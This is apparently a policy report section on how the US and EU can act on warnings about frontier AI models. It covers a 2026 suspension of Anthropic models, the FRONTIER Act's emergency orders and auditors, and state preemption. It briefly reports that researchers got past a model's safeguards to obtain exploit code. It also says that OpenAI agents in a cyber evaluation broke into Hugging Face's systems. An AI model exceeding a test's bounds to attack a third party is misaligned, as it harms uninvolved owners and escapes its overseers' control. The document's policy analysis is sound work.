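The main weakness of voluntary access is that a company can withdraw it when testing matters most. A developer has little to lose from the testing of an ordinary model, but much more if the model is alarming, a rival is about to launch and investors are waiting. It could then refuse access, or limit it to an early checkpoint, a few days or a version with some safeguards still on. Any of these limits could make the model look less capable than it is, and the government might not realise.

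The events of June probably made this worse. Testing used to lead mostly to advice and better safeguards, so companies gained from letting testers examine their models thoroughly. Once a bad result can contribute to a decision to take a model offline, companies have a reason to show testers less. The government can't easily have both the openness of a voluntary system and the freedom to act suddenly on what it learns. It could restore some trust by publishing in advance which results would lead to restrictions and how a company could challenge them.

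If the law made access compulsory, developers could not refuse it, but officials would still have to specify which checkpoint and tools a developer must provide, whether safeguards must be off, and how long access must last. CAISI's agreements already deal with some of these questions, so a law could start from their terms. Voluntary testing could then continue beyond the legal minimum where a company's engineers are willing to help testers get the most out of a model.

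## Legal powers to act on a warning

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic had given it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. The case shows how the United States acts on a warning when no law sets out how it should.

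### The June suspension

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order did not apply to Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone.

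The warning came from another company, Amazon. Its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Officials already knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking. The new claim was that ordinary users might be able to use that ability.

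Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the uplift from Fable 5 in this case was about 1, which means it gave no advantage.

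These results come from a company trying to get its product back, but they are specific enough for government testers to check. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Although the demonstration was harmless, someone might still have been able to extend the same method to something worse, so officials who heard about it that week had reason to want more tests, and perhaps a short pause while they ran them.

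A senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). That complaint is about the company's conduct and doesn't establish how dangerous officials thought the model was. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

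The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

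According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. The last promise covers much more than the weakness that started the dispute. The letter didn't describe any penalty for breaking these promises, so the obvious sanction would be another letter imposing export controls.

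### Can export controls reach a model?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends these letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

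The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the reported worry about China better than it fits a demonstration by Amazon researchers.

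Lawyers doubt both steps of the argument. The first step is that a model is an item the department can control, but the department had previously treated a model's weights or source code as the controlled item, not the model itself. The second is that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it, but when a user in Paris asks a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Hoefer asks whether the export is then the weights, the computation or the capability itself. Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks, leaving these questions open.

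Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor way to act on a warning because it restricts access by nationality. The order barred trusted Canadian engineers at Anthropic from using Fable 5, but an American criminal could have kept using it if the company had been able to check passports. The order also left American staff free to use the models internally. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can already download, so they would do little about a model with published weights.

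Other companies can break such an order by accident. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a business with a controlled model built into its internal tools may make an illegal export if a foreign employee uses one of those tools.

The main advantage is speed. Commerce sent one letter on a Friday afternoon, and the company withdrew the models without waiting for a hearing or public consultation. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on consultation and court review. Hoefer worries that each private letter sets a precedent, and that these precedents can add up to a system of regulation that nobody has publicly proposed.

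Companies also have reason to comply with formally voluntary requests, because the government could send another letter. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary system backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The executive order of 2 June ruled out a mandatory licence for new models. But by the end of the month Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

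### Emergency economic powers and defence production

Two other laws might apply to a model, but neither fits well. Reddie notes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act may be relevant. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the act lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could probably use it against a foreign group's account or a sale of model weights to a foreign buyer. Applying it to an American company's use of its own model in California would be much harder. The act also protects the exchange of information and informational materials, and a developer could argue that a model's written answers qualify.

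The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from industry and require companies to fill government orders before others. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the power to collect information. The power to prioritize orders could help once a warning arrives. For example, the president could use it to make a developer give priority to finding flaws in power companies' software. But both powers exist to get goods or information from companies, so using the act to shut down a model would stretch it at least as far as Commerce stretched export law.

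### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill that also covers reporting and audits, would create a power specifically to act on a warning. Section 8 of its July 2026 text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore stop a training run or a company's own experiments, which an export-control letter can't clearly do.

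Orders can be provisional or final. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

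If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses by 15 April.

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it. By contrast, Anthropic says that in June it got a letter without specifics and some verbal evidence. But section 8 lets the Secretary appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

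Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to decide whether the power is constitutional. On the timetable above, the developer would wait 40 days for review. If the Secretary let the order lapse, no judge would examine the evidence. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so the government could repeat it under section 8 without having to defend it in court.

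The word "imminent" may also be less restrictive than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. So the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster itself may still be far off. Courts might read the word more strictly. A broad reading would let officials act on a test result before anyone has misused the model. That is useful in an early warning system, but it would also give the Secretary a great deal of discretion.

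Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could do the same, might not work under this bill. The definition excludes information the public can already get, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Another part of the definition requires the help to be "not publicly available", so a developer could still argue that help available from a rival's public model doesn't count. Congress should settle whether it does, because models from different companies often reach similar abilities within months.

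The *FRONTIER Act* would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this rule applies depends on the reason the government gives, although the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* presents it as simple. A secretary who cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did, could argue that export law still applied. A judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

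Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Final orders would be made public with redactions, while provisional orders could be withheld from the public, but the relevant committees of Congress would receive a copy within three days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. That department has more experience responding to incidents than Commerce does, because it includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend networks against attack. But Commerce houses CAISI, which has knowledge of individual models, so Homeland Security would need a quick way to get CAISI's advice.

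The bill exempts structured tests. Some exemption is necessary because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and they couldn't work if each success might lead to a shutdown order. But the incident that preceded the bill began in such a test. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

If the exemption depends on what the agents were doing when the incident began, it may cover the whole breach, even though the victim was a real company that had no part in the test. If it depends on which systems the agents attacked, the breach falls outside the exemption and Homeland Security could act. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption as soon as a model acts on any system whose owner hasn't agreed to the test.

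A shutdown power would have been little use during the attack. OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible about a week after the attack ended. Until then, officials wouldn't have known which company to order to shut down which systems.

### Should anyone outside the company be able to block a release?

OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation would have an outside evaluator examine a model and report on it, but the evaluator could not block its release, while Anthropic's framework would let the government block a release.

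OpenAI's approach gives companies less reason to hide things from evaluators, because a bad report doesn't automatically stop a launch. It also keeps officials out of commercial decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during the June dispute that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". But if an evaluator finds something alarming and the company disagrees, the company can go ahead with the release, and a government that wants to stop the release must fall back on something like an export-control letter.

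Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power on the day of the suspension. It said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and that the June order was none of these. The company had asked for such a power before the government acted against it, so self-interest seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The harder problem is deciding what counts as unsafe. Anthropic said that applying the June standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since all safeguards have some weaknesses.

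The power to block a release is worth having, because without it the company with the most to lose controls the last two steps of a warning system, deciding and acting. But the person who can block a release shouldn't also judge the evidence. Under section 8, the Secretary must consult the department's senior AI official but can ignore the advice, and can issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. Congress could require every order to include that official's written opinion, and let a court see it within days.

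### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or source code. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

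A large developer that fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, the same as the penalty for 30 days of a single continuing violation under section 8.

The Commission can also begin with a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This is a better way to record promises than Lutnick's letter, because both sides know what happens if the company breaks them.

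The act mainly concerns models on the European market, so Europe's powers are weaker at the earliest stage of danger. The Commission can get a model withdrawn from that market, but it has little power over an American company that is still training the model or using it only in the United States. A slow dialogue is also better suited to a risk that grows gradually than to a model that someone is already using in an attack.

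### Matching the response to the warning

A government whose only power is to shut a model down will tend to use that power too late or on weak evidence. Officials can avoid this by deciding in advance how to respond to warnings of different strengths.

One design starts with a cheap, sensitive alarm that officials expect to be wrong fairly often, and its only effect is to trigger a second, stricter test. Suppose that 20 of every 100 first-layer alarms are real and 80 are false, as in the earlier example of a detector for accelerations. If the second test confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones, it will confirm 18 real alarms and 8 false ones. A confirmed alarm is therefore right 69% of the time, which is enough to justify blocking a release if a missed jump would do as much harm as a wrongful block. The second test has to be of a different kind, because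 it adds much less if it shares the first one's mistakes.

Set against the powers that exist in the United States, a graded system might look like this:

| Warning | Response | American power today |
|---|---|---|
| One test result far above the trend | Repeat the test with better elicitation | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| A different kind of test agrees | Give defenders early access and release the model in stages | The voluntary process in the June executive order |
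| Testers confirm a severe ability, and the safeguards don't contain it | Suspend public access | An export-control letter, aimed at foreign nationals |
| The model isn't safe even inside the company | Stop internal use or further training | None that is clear; section 8 would create one |

The law goes from requests at the lower levels straight to an order. Section 8 would partly close this gap, because an order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, or only while certain safeguards are missing. For instance, the Secretary could suspend a model's cyber features for new customers and leave the rest alone. But the bill still requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary couldn't use this power just to get a second test done.

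Anthropic is drafting a graded scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about. However, a developer scoring weaknesses in its own product has an incentive to score them low, so CAISI or another outside body should do the scoring when the government relies on the results.

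Officials can also prepare before any warning arrives. Defence planners use capability-based planning, in which they prepare for what an opponent could do without trying to predict who will attack or when. For AI, officials would work out now what hospitals and power companies would need if any model, from any developer, could break into an ordinary company network on its own. When a test shows that a model has reached that level, the response can start the same day. This approach also works for open-weight models, which governments cannot recall by order.

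China already has some of this structure. Its emergency law grades warnings in four colours, from blue up to red, and its 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI risks alongside emergencies such as epidemics. An official who receives a warning about AI can therefore use an existing system to assign responsibility, which the Americans lacked in June. But the colours were designed for floods and disease outbreaks. Somebody still has to decide which result on a cyber range or a virology test would count as orange, and that decision depends on the same uncertain measurements as elsewhere.

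### Acting before a model spreads

The case for strong, early powers is that a dangerous ability becomes much harder to contain with time. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can withdraw it once the weights have been stolen or published. Section 8 would extend an order to modified copies of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer and those who knowingly work with the developer. UK AISI's figures suggest that, even without a leak, open-weight models match a leading model's cyber abilities after 4 to 7 months. A restriction is therefore most valuable in the first weeks, when the evidence is weakest.

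The June case is a bad example of that argument. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, points out that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted to repeat the Amazon researchers' work could have used another model, including a Chinese one. A suspension gains time only when the model can do something that others can't, so officials should have to show this before ordering one.

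The opposing fear is that governments will use such a power arbitrarily or to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration. In February, the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Just Security reports that the designation led some to speculate that the government was singling the company out. Even if unproven, that suspicion can make developers warier of showing officials a worrying test result.

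Just Security suggests a remedy that needs no new law. The Commerce Department could publish what kind of threat it was addressing, what a company must do to remove it, and whether it expects to treat other models the same way. It could do this without describing the weakness itself. Rivals would then know which standard applied to them, and officials would find it harder to apply that standard to only one company.

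## Bills before the US Congress and the gaps they would leave

The emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is useful only if somebody warns the Secretary of Commerce in time. Most of the rest of the bill, H.R. 9925, covers where those warnings would come from. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

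### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The House of Representatives text of July 2026 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is the same threshold as in the state laws. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
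| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or begun to | Report incidents; publish a transparency report with each new model |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization |

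The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws and uses the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its main change is to add cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

### Incident reports

Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As in New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has happened would be enough to start the 72 hours.

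The bill covers more incidents than the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws count theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if somebody is killed or injured, a condition the federal bill drops. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, apparently referring to the Hugging Face breach. She said in a statement released by Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of realising that its agents were responsible, although it doesn't define "loss of control".

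Two other provisions would help officials. A developer that removes sensitive material from a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, whereas California only requires the company to keep a copy. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to small frontier developers as well as large ones.

### Two kinds of outside reviewer

The compliance auditor would check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A company could pass by following a weak framework, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents.

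An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, has to judge whether a very large developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes a simple version of the test, though many people would refuse that risk. Two careful IVOs could also disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10%, and at 10% the model fails.

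The rules for IVOs are stricter than those for ordinary auditors. An IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It must report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer can't ask for changes first. If it decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who can then consider an emergency order.

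Nobody can sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so its main risk is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a good reason to document the problems it finds.

### A new ability that has harmed no one

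Under the July text, the 72-hour reporting duty still wouldn't apply to the company in the earlier example, which discovers that its unreleased model could help someone make a known biological weapon, because that finding is not a critical safety incident. The federal bill therefore has the same gap as the state laws.

The bill has one clause that the state laws lack. An IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days if it decides that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer holds, in light of "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes" to the model. This is the closest the bill comes to a capability report, but the clause covers only very large developers. If the IVO thinks the safeguards can cope with a new ability, officials may hear nothing until the next regular report.

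The seven days also start late. The bill requires a developer to give its IVO information on request, but not to volunteer a finding. If the IVO asks for test results once a month, it might see the finding 30 days after the company does. If it then takes two weeks to reach a conclusion, its report could arrive on day 51, though an imminent risk would reach the Secretary by day 47. Congress could shorten this delay considerably by requiring developers to tell their IVO within 72 hours when a model passes one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

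Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework comes closer to requiring developers to report capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, developers would have to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement, among other things. The summary doesn't mention dangerous biological capabilities. The framework has yet to be written into a bill.

### Four jumps the bill might miss

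How much officials would learn depends heavily on which developer has the model and how it uses it.

| Jump | Relevant parts of the July text | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| A strong model trained below 10^26 operations | Definition of a frontier model (section 2) | Nothing from the developer |
| A model used only inside the company | Summaries on internal use (section 4) and IVO reports (section 5) | A summary every three months from a large developer, and fuller reports on a very large one |
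| An ability found months after release | Supplementary IVO reports (section 5) | A report if a very large developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, and usually nothing about other developers |
| A foreign model with downloadable weights | Transparency and incident reports (section 4), which are hard to enforce abroad | Mostly what government testers find for themselves |

A developer that stays below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations has no duties under it, however capable its model is. The model might be a small one specialised in biology, or a general one trained more efficiently than rival models. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill requires officials to consider advances in efficiency when they set the threshold, although those advances are a reason to lower it.

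The bill's preemption clause, section 9, makes this worse. It bars states from placing certain duties on any "artificial intelligence developer", a term that covers anyone who builds an AI model, not just frontier developers. A state therefore couldn't require the maker of a small biology model to report catastrophic risks, even though no federal duty would apply to that company.

The bill is better on internal use. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of their risk assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule. An IVO would also have to examine internal use as well as public release, so it could learn much more than the summaries contain.

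The large exception is for companies with little revenue. A start-up could raise $20 billion, spend it all on training and use the resulting model only for its own research. Because its revenue would be below $50 million, it would not have to provide a framework, audits or summaries, and it would need a transparency report only once it deployed something. The state laws have the same weakness because they also have a revenue test. Congress could drop the revenue test without covering small companies, because the spending test already excludes them.

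After releasing a model, a developer owes a new transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A modification means a change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. If a user gives a six-month-old model better tools and finds that it can break into hospital networks, the developer owes no new report because it has changed nothing.

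The seven-day clause suits this case well, because "new information" can come from anyone. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time. But a developer in the middle tier has no IVO, and its yearly auditor only checks whether it followed its framework.

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. Such a company would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but an American court would struggle to collect a fine from it if it had no American assets. An emergency order also couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Officials would have to download the model and test it themselves, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. The bill authorises no money for such testing.

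### Three other designs

The funding provision was in an earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, which they released for comment on 4 June. It would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times CAISI's current appropriation and slightly more than UK AISI's estimated budget. (An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money.) CAISI would also have overseen the frontier rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

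The draft was 269 pages long and might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to a different committee, so Congress could pass the reporting duties without the money for testing, or the other way round. Either half would be much weaker alone, since IVOs have little access to foreign developers and CAISI has no power to demand an unreleased American model.

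The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department is a sensible choice for nuclear risks because it already has the classified knowledge and the laboratories. But the penalty depends on deployment, so the bill is weaker against models that a company never releases. The bill also relies on a compute threshold to determine which models it covers.

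The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, was narrower. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from frontier models. A short list makes it easier to write tests and hire specialists, but the office would have missed a jump in automated AI research unless the jump also showed up in one of the listed fields. The bill expired a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

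### The November rewrite

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Its biggest change is "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she hadn't released the full text.

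*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The July text doesn't require companies to report figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, so the self-improvement rules could close part of the gap on internal use. Their effect will depend on details such as which figures companies must disclose and how often. Wider incident reporting might also cover a new ability that hasn't harmed anyone, but the published descriptions don't make this clear. None of the descriptions mentions a lower compute threshold or a power to lower the current one.

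Floor preemption would at least let states fill such gaps. The July text would not, because section 9 would preempt state rules on reporting any event in a model's development or testing that bears on its potential for catastrophic harm, including a worrying test result. New York therefore couldn't require companies to report dangerous capabilities promptly, and the July text wouldn't create a federal requirement to do so.

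Somebody would still have to decide whether the state or the federal law protects people more. Alan Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has fought federal attempts to override state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of whether such a test would satisfy the group. California's law is hard to compare with the federal bill. Its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as "large" in California and not under the federal bill. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the two methods might lead to opposite results.

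### When state law would end and federal law begin

A more immediate problem with the July text is timing. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties would begin later. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027 and the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO nine months later, the clause would have applied for nine months before any IVO was licensed.

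| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Preemption takes effect |
| 28 December 2027 | Deadline for the department to open a channel for incident reports and issue rules on frameworks and IVOs |
| 1 July 2028 | Large developers must have a published framework and a compliance auditor |
| 1 April 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| 1 October 2029 | Latest date for the first regular IVO report |

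Developers might not have to report incidents to any American government for up to six months. It could be 27 months before anyone independent judges whether their safeguards are adequate. Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, would never start. The gap would grow if the department missed its deadlines or licensed an IVO later, because the bill sets no date for the first licence.

It is unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. However, the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft was unclear in the same way. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft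 would not override those laws, but Trahan's office later told reporters that they would be federalised. Companies could stop reporting while courts decided whether the state laws still applied.

Floor preemption, which overrides only state rules weaker than the federal ones, would reduce this problem but might not remove it. California's 15-day rule might be preempted as soon as the bill became law because it is weaker than the federal 72-hour rule, even if nobody had to follow the federal rule yet. The simplest solution is to end each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins. Developers would then have to keep following existing state laws for another year or two.

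### The argument over preemption

In their summary, the sponsors defend section 9 on the grounds that it matches preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the rules, so the states would keep a role. These are reasonable replies to the charge that the bill shuts the states out, but the timing objection remains, because on the first day the federal government wouldn't yet be performing most of the functions it is meant to take over.

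The June draft had a different weakness. It would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the bar. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it in June. One signer, the Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a December debate (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

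The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the draft's, but it never expires. It covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects that matter most for early warning. Some critics of the draft still preferred the July bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

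The technology industry wants one set of rules. At the same December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question is whether the country has a harmonised approach. He warned that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal law as usual.

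Schruers has a better case on AI law in general than on frontier safety. His examples came from online age checks, where some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use. The frontier laws apply to a handful of very large developers, and the main state laws require nearly the same information. CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws.

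### What divided government makes likely

All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. That timetable looks very unlikely because the rewrite was unfinished at the end of November and Obernolte did not support it.

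In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

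AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might slow the industry. His administration also opposes some state laws. In February the White House called Fiefia's Utah bill "unfixable". The bill, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports, died in the state senate.

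Democrats are also divided. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described how some members wanted to compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, so enforcing the ban would require a reliable way to measure that ability. Incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI that might take over some of their work.

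A deal is still possible. Purser is more optimistic than she was a year ago, because the public is paying more attention and the states keep passing laws. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The companies that signed the September accord have accepted external auditors in principle.

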